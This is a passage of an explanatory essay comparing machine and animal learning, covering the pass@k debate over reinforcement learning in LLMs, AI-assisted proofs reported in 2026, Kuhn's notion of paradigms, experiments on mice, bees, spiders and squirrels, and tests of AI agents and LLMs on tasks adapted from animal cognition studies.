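A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

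pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 60% would be very useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding and for questions about images. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to use good reasoning it was already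 capable of, and that it can even narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

Narrowing can follow from the way the training works. If an unusual approach to a problem succeeds once in 200 attempts, a group of eight attempts will usually miss it. The algorithm strengthens approaches that often succeed on other problems, and these may crowd out the unusual one. When Yue and colleagues increased the group to 32 attempts, the range of solvable problems grew slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. By contrast, a small model distilled from the written reasoning of a stronger one solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

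A later experiment supports them on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training was in how the answers were formatted, though longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

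Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts answers that are right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used another LLM to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

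They also showed mathematically why rewarding answers can improve reasoning that nobody marks. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average scores are:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

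Suppose half the attempts use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which succeeds 10% of the time. The average scores are then +0.8 for sound reasoning and −0.8 for unsound reasoning. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. But the argument applies only if some attempts are already sound, so it doesn't show that training can produce reasoning the base model never had.

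Luck probably explains only part of the original result. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. But these samples were small, and the evidence from coding, where guessing correctly is nearly impossible, is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer coding benchmark even with many attempts.

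Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one type of puzzle, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject all others. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

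Ordinary training failed too, because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped a little, but fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. After they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained models did less well when a problem called for a different kind of solution. For example, after learning to simulate balls bouncing in rotating boxes, they struggled with special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly.

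So the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes at least partly from the usual training recipe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning give this recipe no signal. Two ways around this are partial credit and a curriculum that leads up to hard problems gradually.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on what the model already knows. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught versions of a small model to solve problems in it by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50–60% accuracy, while those that knew both passed 95%. The latter improved mostly by learning which method suited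 which problem, and no model invented a third method.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided that it succeeds at least occasionally during training. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, some models that could do every step reliably still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

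This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. It implies that a "new ability" can be either a new combination of skills or a new basic skill. Reinforcement learning can teach a model combinations that it almost never produced before, but these experiments give little sign that it teaches the basic skills. However, all of them used models far smaller than the best ones of 2026.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

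On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, 372 by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model produced them, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields. Some results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

One result with a Lean version was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which each point gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each line between two points has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Some networks have a colouring that satisfies nearly all the rules, and in others every colouring breaks nearly all of them. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, telling these two kinds apart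 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down a proposed solution with so much repetition that checking a few places will reveal an error. The AI used neither of researchers' two well-known candidates, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Human researchers had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three of them rushed to publish their own milestone result once rumours of the AI proof spread.

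The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which means that the usual estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

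According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for this proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No readable version of the proof exists. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran past 250,000 pages.

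An earlier AI proof, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is easier to assess. This weaker hypothesis says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

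These results make it hard to believe that AI systems can only repeat solutions they have seen, but they don't settle the narrower dispute about reinforcement learning. A system that can check its own proofs can make thousands of attempts and keep one that works, which turns a rare success into a reliable one without any new ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have not shown what their base models could do with the same tools and number of attempts. Still, a base model would be extremely unlikely to write a 17-million-line proof by chance. Whatever each stage of training contributes, the complete systems combine known steps in ways that nobody had managed before. For the Unique Games Conjecture, at least one expert considers the central construction itself new.

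### Kuhn's account of revolutions

Researchers and companies often call reasoning models a new paradigm, but Kuhn used the word more specifically. A Kuhnian paradigm is centered on exemplars, which are solved problems that guide later work, as Newton's treatment of motion did. During long periods of normal science, researchers apply the same approach to more problems and make it more precise without questioning its foundations. Anomalies, the problems that resist this approach, accumulate, and if enough of them matter, the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows when researchers adopt a different paradigm, with its own exemplars and its own idea of which problems are important.

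A new paradigm need not be better in every way at first. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose system initially failed to explain some planetary movements that the old one could.

Dhar divides the history of AI into four paradigms and identifies the obstacle that ended each of the first three. Expert systems used hand-written rules, which took years to extract from experts. Machine learning found rules in data, but people first had to describe the data in terms a machine could use, for example by turning a medical scan into a list like "inflammation" and "large spots on the liver". Deep learning worked directly on raw images, sound and text, but each system still did one job. Dhar's fourth paradigm is pretrained models such as GPT-3, which perform many tasks they were not specifically trained for.

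This last change altered what researchers build. A hospital that wanted to predict pneumonia used to train a model on its own cases, and that model might not work at a nearby hospital. Now it can start with a general model that already links pneumonia to other conditions. But Dhar concedes that the exemplar stayed the same, since both of the last two paradigms rest on deep neural networks. In Kuhn's terms, pretrained models therefore look more like a very successful extension of deep learning than a replacement for it. Dhar also expects another paradigm to replace the current one, partly because people cannot see how these models reach their answers.

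Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, question how well Kuhn's concept of a paradigm fits the field. They prefer to speak of model-types, such as neural networks or decision trees. Like a paradigm, a model-type guides which problems researchers choose and which solutions they try. If a network fails, for instance, its supporters may blame a lack of data or compute and keep the network. But a model-type is a tool that works well or badly on a given task, whereas a theory such as Newton's laws makes claims about the world that could be false.

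Dotan and Milli argue that a successful model-type also changes the standards by which researchers judge it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision competitions with deep networks in the year and a half before AlexNet's victory, but with far less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was an important difference. Its 2010 competition had about 1.5 million images in 1,000 categories, while its main rival had under 20,000 images in 20 categories. After 2012, more researchers came to see performance with huge amounts of data and compute as the proper test of a method. Deep networks do best under those conditions, which also favour organisations that can afford the data and compute. Researchers who cared more about learning from little data could reasonably have preferred another test, so AlexNet's victory could not prove that deep learning was better in general.

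Whether reasoning models seem revolutionary may also depend on the standards used to judge them. They do best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The advance therefore looks huge when researchers measure progress mainly by mathematics and coding, and less impressive when they measure it by fiction or by recognising places. The dispute over pass@k is partly about standards too, because it depends on whether a model's ability means what it does on the first attempt or what it could do in a thousand attempts.

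### The three senses applied

Reasoning models build on old ideas rather than displacing them, so in that sense they are not a revolution. They use the same transformers and pretraining as other LLMs, and add reinforcement learning, which is older than either. There was no obvious crisis either, since models without reasoning kept improving, only more slowly. Combining the parts so successfully was a real discovery, but one of the kind Kuhn would have expected from normal science.

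The case for a revolution is stronger if "revolutionary" refers to pace. The three Epoch measures that show acceleration are better evidence of a break than the two years of data before AlexNet. But they cover a limited range of tasks, and WeirdML is a reason not to assume that progress sped up on all tasks.

The case for a new paradigm is strongest for new kinds of abilities. No earlier AI system proved anything comparable to the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. Forbus's version of this standard also requires wide use and significant benefits, and a proof from an unreleased model does not yet meet those requirements. The public reasoning models come closer because programmers and scientists already use them daily.

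## What can simple animals do?

Mathematical proofs are poor evidence about the abilities that LeCun and Sutton think machines lack, since cats and squirrels have those abilities without being able to write proofs. Experiments that measure how much experience an animal needs to learn an unfamiliar task are better evidence. They also show where people's intuitions about animals are wrong, because the same mouse can do very well in one experiment and very badly in another.

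### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone for seven hours. The maze's entrance corridor ends in a T-junction, each arm leads to another T-junction, and this continues for six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Junctions on the same level have the same shape. One dead end had a port that gave a drop of water when a mouse poked it, at most once every 90 seconds.

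Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day. Another ten had water in their cages and got none in the maze. One mouse in this second group hardly entered the maze, so the results cover 19 mice. An infrared camera recorded about 2,000 navigation decisions per mouse per hour.

The thirsty mice had no indication that the maze held water, but all ten found it within about 33 minutes. Their first trips from the entrance to the water port could take hundreds of steps between junctions. The shortest route takes six steps, and the mice began to use it after a few rewards. Their rate of wrong turns fell to about 37% of its starting level over roughly ten rewards. Late in the night, about 75% of trips to the water had no wrong turns, and the fastest took two seconds.

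Rosenberg and colleagues describe the perfect route as a 10-bit choice. A bit is the information in one fair coin flip. At each of six junctions the mouse can go left, go right or turn back, so the route requires

6 × log₂(3) ≈ 9.5 bits

which they round to ten. The chance of calling ten coin flips correctly is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Without the rounding, a mouse choosing at random would get all six junctions right once in 3^6 = 729 tries. This makes the task sound a little harder than it is, because mice prefer to keep moving forward. A mouse that never turned back would reach the right dead end once in 64 tries. Even so, luck cannot produce a success rate of 75%.

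Mice look far less capable in a common one-bit laboratory task, in which they turn a small steering wheel one of two ways depending on where a light appears. Caltech's *Mice Can Learn Much Faster than Previously Thought* reports that a mouse may need 10,000 trials to learn the task and still be right only 80% of the time. Training takes three to six weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that a mouse needs about 5,000 rewards to learn that single bit, compared with about one reward per bit in the maze. A comparison could therefore favor either machines or mice, depending on which task the researcher picks.

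Caltech also reports that graduate students who explored a video-game copy of the maze needed about as many successes as the mice did.

### Sudden improvement and the question of smell

Some mice improved suddenly. One found the port after 75 seconds in the maze, but its rate of collecting water didn't rise until 1,380 seconds, when it increased fivefold. At 2,070 seconds it began taking long, direct routes to the water from other parts of the maze five times as often as before. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed a similarly sudden increase in long, direct routes, while the others improved more gradually.

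Rosenberg and colleagues call these moments "sudden insight" and think they challenge standard models of reinforcement learning, in which every reward changes behaviour only slightly. But a jump in performance is weak evidence about the process behind it. The small language model that Sun and colleagues trained on factory puzzles also improved abruptly, although training changed its weights only in small steps.

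Reviewers for eLife, which published the study, had two main doubts, one of them statistical. An early version of the paper compared a sudden step with a curve that rises forever, although the 90-second pause capped rewards at 40 an hour. Gradual learning therefore fit badly whatever the mice did. Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the curve with one that levels off and can rise quickly or slowly. The new curve rose rapidly for six of the ten mice, though the timing for one of them was too uncertain to count.

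The reviewers also raised the possibility that a mouse could follow its own scent trail back to the water without remembering the route. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the whole maze by 180 degrees for two experienced mice, and only the floor for two others, so that any trail would lead to the opposite dead end. Three of the four went to the water port first, and the fourth tried the wrong end once before finding it. The mice did notice the change, visiting the wrong end 1.8 times as often as before and collecting water at only 0.7 times their earlier rate. Because the test came after at least six hours in the maze, it cannot rule out that scent helped them learn the route.

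### Exploration with and without a map

The mice kept exploring after they knew where the water was. Thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze doing something other than going directly to the water or directly home. Mice that weren't thirsty had nothing to gain from the maze, yet they spent almost as much of the night in it.

To measure how well the mice searched, Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen 32 different ones, half the total:

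efficiency = 32 / number of visits

A perfect searcher, which never repeats a dead end, scores 1. A random walker scores 0.23, and the mice averaged 0.39. Most of their advantage can be explained by simple turning habits, without a mental map of places already visited. At junctions, mice tend to go forward instead of back, to alternate left and right turns, and to take a side branch that leads outwards towards the exit. A simulated walker that had the same turning probabilities and remembered only its last move was about 87% as efficient as a real mouse.

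These rules do not explain how a thirsty mouse runs straight to the water, which requires some memory of the route. Scientists usually credit this kind of fast learning to the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on mutant mice that lack both. In a three-dimensional labyrinth, the mutants still learned a complex route, applied what they had learned to similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. They were slower mainly because they explored less efficiently. Sejnowski complained that deep learning had copied the cortex and little else, and these mice show how much the rest of the brain can do alone.

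Computer models in the same study suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse is building a picture of its surroundings. If so, counting rewards understates how much experience the mouse has used, because ten rewards may come after thousands of unrewarded steps.

### Bees and a two-step puzzle

Insects manage with far smaller brains. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 neurons for a honeybee worker and 100,000 for a fruit fly, while *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* cites an estimate of 960,000 for the honeybee. A human brain has about 85 billion. These counts aren't directly comparable to the number of parameters in a neural network, because a parameter is more like a connection between neurons, and one neuron may have thousands of connections.

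Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a box with sugar water under a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had the boxes without a teacher, two for 36 hours over 12 days and the third for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened one. Some bees had opened a simpler, one-step box alone in an earlier study, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), so the unrewarded first step probably stopped the bees in the 2024 study.

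Even deliberate training was difficult. Bees would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, and a beginner took about two days to train. The experimenters then let 15 untrained bees forage beside trained ones for up to 40 sessions of at most 20 minutes each. Five learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step. Only two of those five opened ten or more boxes alone.

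The bees may not have understood the puzzle. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, then went around the red one and pushed it from the other side. Others squeezed between the tabs, shifting both in a single movement. Five of the ten bees that watched a squeezing demonstrator solved the puzzle, and none of the five that watched the other kind did. An observer following close behind a squeezing demonstrator made nearly the same movement itself, so it may have learned only to associate one movement with sugar. This evidence is weak, though, because all five successes would fall in the squeezing group about 8% of the time even if the demonstrator's technique made no difference.

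### Spiders that plan a route

*Portia* is a group of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by approaching indirectly. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of only tens of thousands for much larger spiders.

Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider. Each trial began with the spider on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. Water surrounded the platform below, and these spiders avoid getting wet. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down, cross the platform and choose between two roundabout walkways. By then it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one.

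Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders chose correctly and 15 did not, while guessing would have produced about 133 of each. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus, so it could not have learned the answer by trial and error. A fixed habit of taking detours is also an unlikely explanation. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) sometimes added a direct path. After seeing prey, the spiders more often took the direct path when there was one and the detour when there was not. After seeing pieces of leaf, they never took the detour.

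Another experiment tested whether *Portia* can solve a problem unlike anything it normally meets. Researchers put a spider on a small island in a tray of water. It could try to leave the island by leaping or by swimming, and the researchers had decided at random which method would work. If the spider used that method, they made waves that carried it forward, and if it used the other, they made waves that pushed it back. *Portia* usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after a failure.

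Cross and Jackson gave this test to nine species, and seven passed. All seven hunt by plucking other spiders' webs, trying different signals until one draws the prey closer. The other two species, which are not known to hunt this way, showed no sign of solving the problem. Trial and error that evolved for hunting seems to have carried over to a new situation. The skill therefore seems more general than a single instinct, but less general than success on a new problem might suggest.

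### Squirrels that judge a leap

A squirrel leaping between branches needs to make good decisions and have the body control to carry them out. Walking farther out on a branch shortens the gap to the next one, but the branch also bends more and absorbs more of the force of the jump. Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) studied how free-ranging fox squirrels handle this trade-off in *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*. They built three artificial branches that had the same thickness but bent by different amounts, so the squirrels could not use thickness to judge how much each would bend.

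On the stiffest branch, squirrels walked far out before crossing. On the most flexible one, they jumped earlier, over gaps of more than three body lengths. Hunt and colleagues modelled the choice as minimising a total cost:

total cost = a × (cost of distance) + b × (cost of bending)

They then found the values of a and b that best matched the squirrels' choices. With a and b equal, the model's predicted take-off points were wrong by 1.16 body lengths on average. With bending weighted about six times as heavily as distance, the error fell to 0.31.

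In a second experiment, five squirrels jumped from a thin steel beam that bent nearly three times as much as anything they had jumped from before. At first they missed the ideal landing height by up to half a body length. Over five trials they reduced the error, mainly by changing their take-off speed. None of them fell, because they could grab the perch and swing under or over it. A robot with equally good aim but a worse grip might have fallen on the first attempt.

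Hunt and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that on harder leaps, across gaps of three to five body lengths, squirrels usually kicked off a vertical wall in mid-leap, mostly to slow down before landing. They never did this on the shortest gaps.

### Adapting to injury and change

An animal also has to cope when its own body changes. *Recovery of locomotion after injury in Drosophila depends on proprioception* (Isakov, Buchanan and colleagues, 2016) describes how fruit flies recovered after the researchers removed a foreleg. Before the operation, the flies turned left and right equally often on average. Afterwards they turned strongly away from the injured side, but this bias disappeared over time. The researchers' mathematical model could reproduce the recovery by redistributing force between the left and right legs.

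Flies with mutations that impair proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, recovered much less well. This suggests that a healthy fly uses feedback from its remaining legs to correct its walk. Alternatively, animals might have a ready-made gait for walking with a missing leg and just switch to it. According to *Unsupervised learning reveals rapid gait adaptation after leg loss and regrowth*, a study of spiders, learning from errors should restore performance gradually, while switching to a ready-made gait should restore it almost at once. The flies' recovery over time fits learning better, though part of it could also come from healing.

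Mice also adapt to changes in their surroundings. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes one after another, and in each they took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience. Neither experiment followed the animals for their whole lives, so these are only samples of lifelong learning.

### Simple causes and familiar tasks

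If four turning probabilities explain most of a mouse's search, and one squeezing movement may explain a bee's success, other clever behaviour may have equally simple causes. A success rate alone is therefore not enough to show planning or insight. The detour experiments are more convincing than most because they removed the prey from view and sometimes put the wrong walkway first, which rules out several simple strategies.

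But the simplest explanation need not be the most likely. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should base their starting hypothesis on what they already know about an animal. *Portia* hunts dangerous prey whose habits vary, and jumping spiders have relatively large brain regions for learning and memory. Complex cognition is therefore a reasonable starting hypothesis for *Portia*, though it still needs testing.

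Whether a behavior has a simple cause also matters less for comparing animals with machines than for a theory of animal minds. If four rules are enough to search a maze well, engineers can program a robot to follow them, and the robot will have that part of the mouse's ability.

The objection that animals are tested on what they evolved to do is harder to answer. Mice live in tunnels, and their turning probabilities varied so little between individuals that Rosenberg and colleagues suspect they are innate. Likewise, *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice learned the layout of an arena but did not have to learn that a shorter escape route is better. Ten rewards are enough for a mouse partly because evolution has already equipped it for the task, so the number is not a fair measure of learning from nothing. The steering wheel task may come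 closer to testing that, but it is unpleasant and unnatural, and a bored mouse may give wrong answers just to explore.

The bees' box is a useful exception, since wild bees are unlikely to come across anything like it. The bees did much worse on it, with only a third of them learning, and only with a teacher. Animals seem to learn quickly when a problem resembles those their ancestors faced, and more slowly and less reliably when it doesn't.

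With that qualification, the experiments support five abilities as a standard for machines:

- **Learning from few rewards.** A mouse learns a six-junction route after about ten successes, though it also learns from a great deal of unrewarded exploration.
- **Exploring without instruction.** Mice search a new place efficiently even when they have no reward to find.
- **Solving new problems.** *Portia* can choose a route in an unfamiliar apparatus on its first attempt, and some bees can learn an unnatural puzzle from another bee.
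- **Adapting for life.** Flies correct their walk after losing a leg, and mice learn new mazes as adults. The evidence here covers days or weeks, not whole lives.
- **Controlling a body.** Squirrels adjust to an unfamiliar beam within five leaps and recover from bad landings without falling.

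## How do machines fare on tests made for animals?

Researchers have adapted several animal experiments for machines. Some machines did far worse than the animals, and others did about as well. The outcome often depended on how much of the task the machine had to do itself.

### The embodied Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person conversing with it could tell it from a human. Zador, Escola and colleagues, including LeCun, Bengio and Sejnowski, proposed a version for animals in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). An artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes this "embodied Turing test" if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from the living animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

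Like Yudkowsky's comparison of the mouse and Einstein, the proposal assumes that most of the work towards human-level AI is matching animals. Evolution refined how animals move, handle new situations and save energy over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought came very late. Zador and colleagues would start with worms and continue through flies, fish and rodents to primates, building each stage on the last. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) goes further and hypothesises that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But all those examples evolved, so they don't rule out general intelligence without a body.

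Scoring the test is hard. Zador and colleagues would compare the artificial animal with large sets of recordings, which now include three-dimensional video of animals' normal behaviour. But two mice never behave identically, so someone has to decide how large a difference still counts as a match. They also have to decide which behaviours to include, because a simulated mouse could walk convincingly and still be unable to learn a maze.

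Resembling an animal is also different from being as capable as one. An artificial beaver that replayed recorded movements might look right until the river changed course, while one that built a stronger dam by a method no beaver uses would fail the test. Zador and colleagues would let research groups emphasise different abilities, such as movement, memory or social behaviour. That makes the test more practical, but passing one version is then little evidence that a machine could pass the others.

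### Chicks and agents in matching chambers

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, ran a much narrower version with newborn chicks. Chicks can walk on their first day. Experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, so they can give a machine nearly the same visual surroundings.

The chick data came from a 2013 experiment by Justin Wood. Each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone for two weeks in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one on a screen, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it.

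In the second week, Wood showed the object on one screen and nothing on the other to test whether the chicks had imprinted. The chicks spent an average of 88% of their time near the object, and every one preferred it.

A harder test measured whether the chicks could recognise the object from a new angle. One screen showed the familiar object, usually from one of 11 viewpoints the chick had never seen. The other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the viewpoint used in the first week. On most trials, the wrong object was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick remembered. A chick that had only memorised a picture would choose wrongly. Yet 87% of the chicks reliably preferred the object they had grown up with.

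Pak and colleagues built virtual copies of the chambers in a video-game engine and raised 312 artificial agents in them. Each agent had a camera, a small visual network of two convolutional layers, and a reinforcement-learning system that chose whether to move or turn. Each agent's only reward came from one of three "curiosity" algorithms, which rewarded experiences that were new or hard to predict. After a million time steps, Pak and colleagues froze the weights and gave the agents the chicks' tests.

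The agents did much worse:

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object, with the other screen blank | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, as one would expect if they had learned a particular view of the familiar object rather than the object itself. Luck could account for a good share of even the 5% that succeeded, if Pak and colleagues held agents to the same statistical threshold as chicks.

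Pak and colleagues also partly address the scoring problem. They measured how far individual chicks typically differed from the chick average, and counted machines as a match only if the machines' average fell within that range, since no algorithm can predict chicks better than chicks predict each other. By this standard, there were large gaps between machines and chicks in imprinting, and in recognition under three of the four rearing conditions. However, a group of machines could have the right average even if its members behaved nothing like chicks. Individual machines varied far more than individual chicks, although the machines all had the same design and surroundings.

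### Do transformers need more data than a chick?

The agents might have failed because they could not learn to see properly from so little variety. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* by studying vision alone. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as an LLM processes words. Researchers generally think it needs a lot of data, because its design assumes almost nothing about how images are arranged.

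Pandey and colleagues recorded 80,000 images through the camera of an agent moving around each virtual chamber, at ten per second. They trained the networks without labels, using time as the only guide. For the image at time t, the error was:

L = −log [ (e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / Σ e^(s(t, k)/τ) ], summed over every other image k in the batch

Here s measures how similar the network's internal descriptions of two images are, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The error falls when the network's description of an image is similar to its descriptions of the next two images and different from its descriptions of the rest. An object rarely changes into another within a third of a second, but the view of it changes, so the network learns to ignore differences of view and keep what identifies the object.

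These networks could not walk towards an object, so Pandey and colleagues froze their weights and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the networks' internal descriptions. When the classifier was trained on labelled examples from 11 viewpoint ranges, the transformers equalled or beat the chicks on the twelfth. With labels from only one range, they did about as well as the chicks on the other 11. Larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones. Convolutional networks outperformed the transformers by 7.3%, possibly because their design already reflects how images are arranged.

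Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers need no more data than newborn chicks. The evidence supports this if we count only different images. The networks trained on 80,000 images, which would take just over two hours to see at ten images a second. If a chick's brain learns from about ten images a second and the chick is awake half the time, it gets around 430,000 on its first day. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of eight million views, compared with about three million in a chick's first week. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to count a chick's training examples.

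The labels are a bigger problem, since nobody told the chicks which object was which. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version with no labels at any stage. It scored significantly above chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

The two experiments suggest that vision was not the main obstacle for the agents. They had to learn to see, move and want to be near the object all at the same time. Their rewards may have made this harder than it is for a chick, which hatches with a drive to stay near something familiar. The agents sought novelty, so they could become attached to the object only as a side effect of its being the most interesting thing in a bare room. An agent with a more chick-like drive and a larger network might do much better.

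### Animal-AI and the comparison with children

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a wider range of problems than chicks face in a bare chamber, using tests borrowed from experiments on animal cognition. It objected that AI researchers usually test a system on tasks almost identical to those it trained on, while psychologists try to surprise the animal.

The player is a ball in a walled, three-dimensional arena 40 times as wide as the ball. It has to reach green and yellow balls, which stand for food, and avoid red balls and danger zones. Its score falls steadily as time passes. There are 900 tasks in ten levels. The early levels involve fetching food and finding a way around walls, some transparent. Later levels require the player to remember food that has disappeared from view, or to use an object as a tool to get food.

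In 2019, more than 60 entrants competed to build agents for these tasks, which they had not seen beforehand. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the outcome disappointing. Even the best agents did significantly worse than children in every category except fetching food, judging quantities and keeping an internal model of the surroundings.

Five years later, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had played the same 40. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as "go forward 10" or "turn left 90 degrees". It could write down its reasoning before it moved.

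The models managed some tasks in the two easiest levels and occasionally succeeded in harder ones. They never beat the top ten agents from 2019, and the children did better than them on every level. Showing the models a worked example, to match the short video the children had watched, made no consistent difference.

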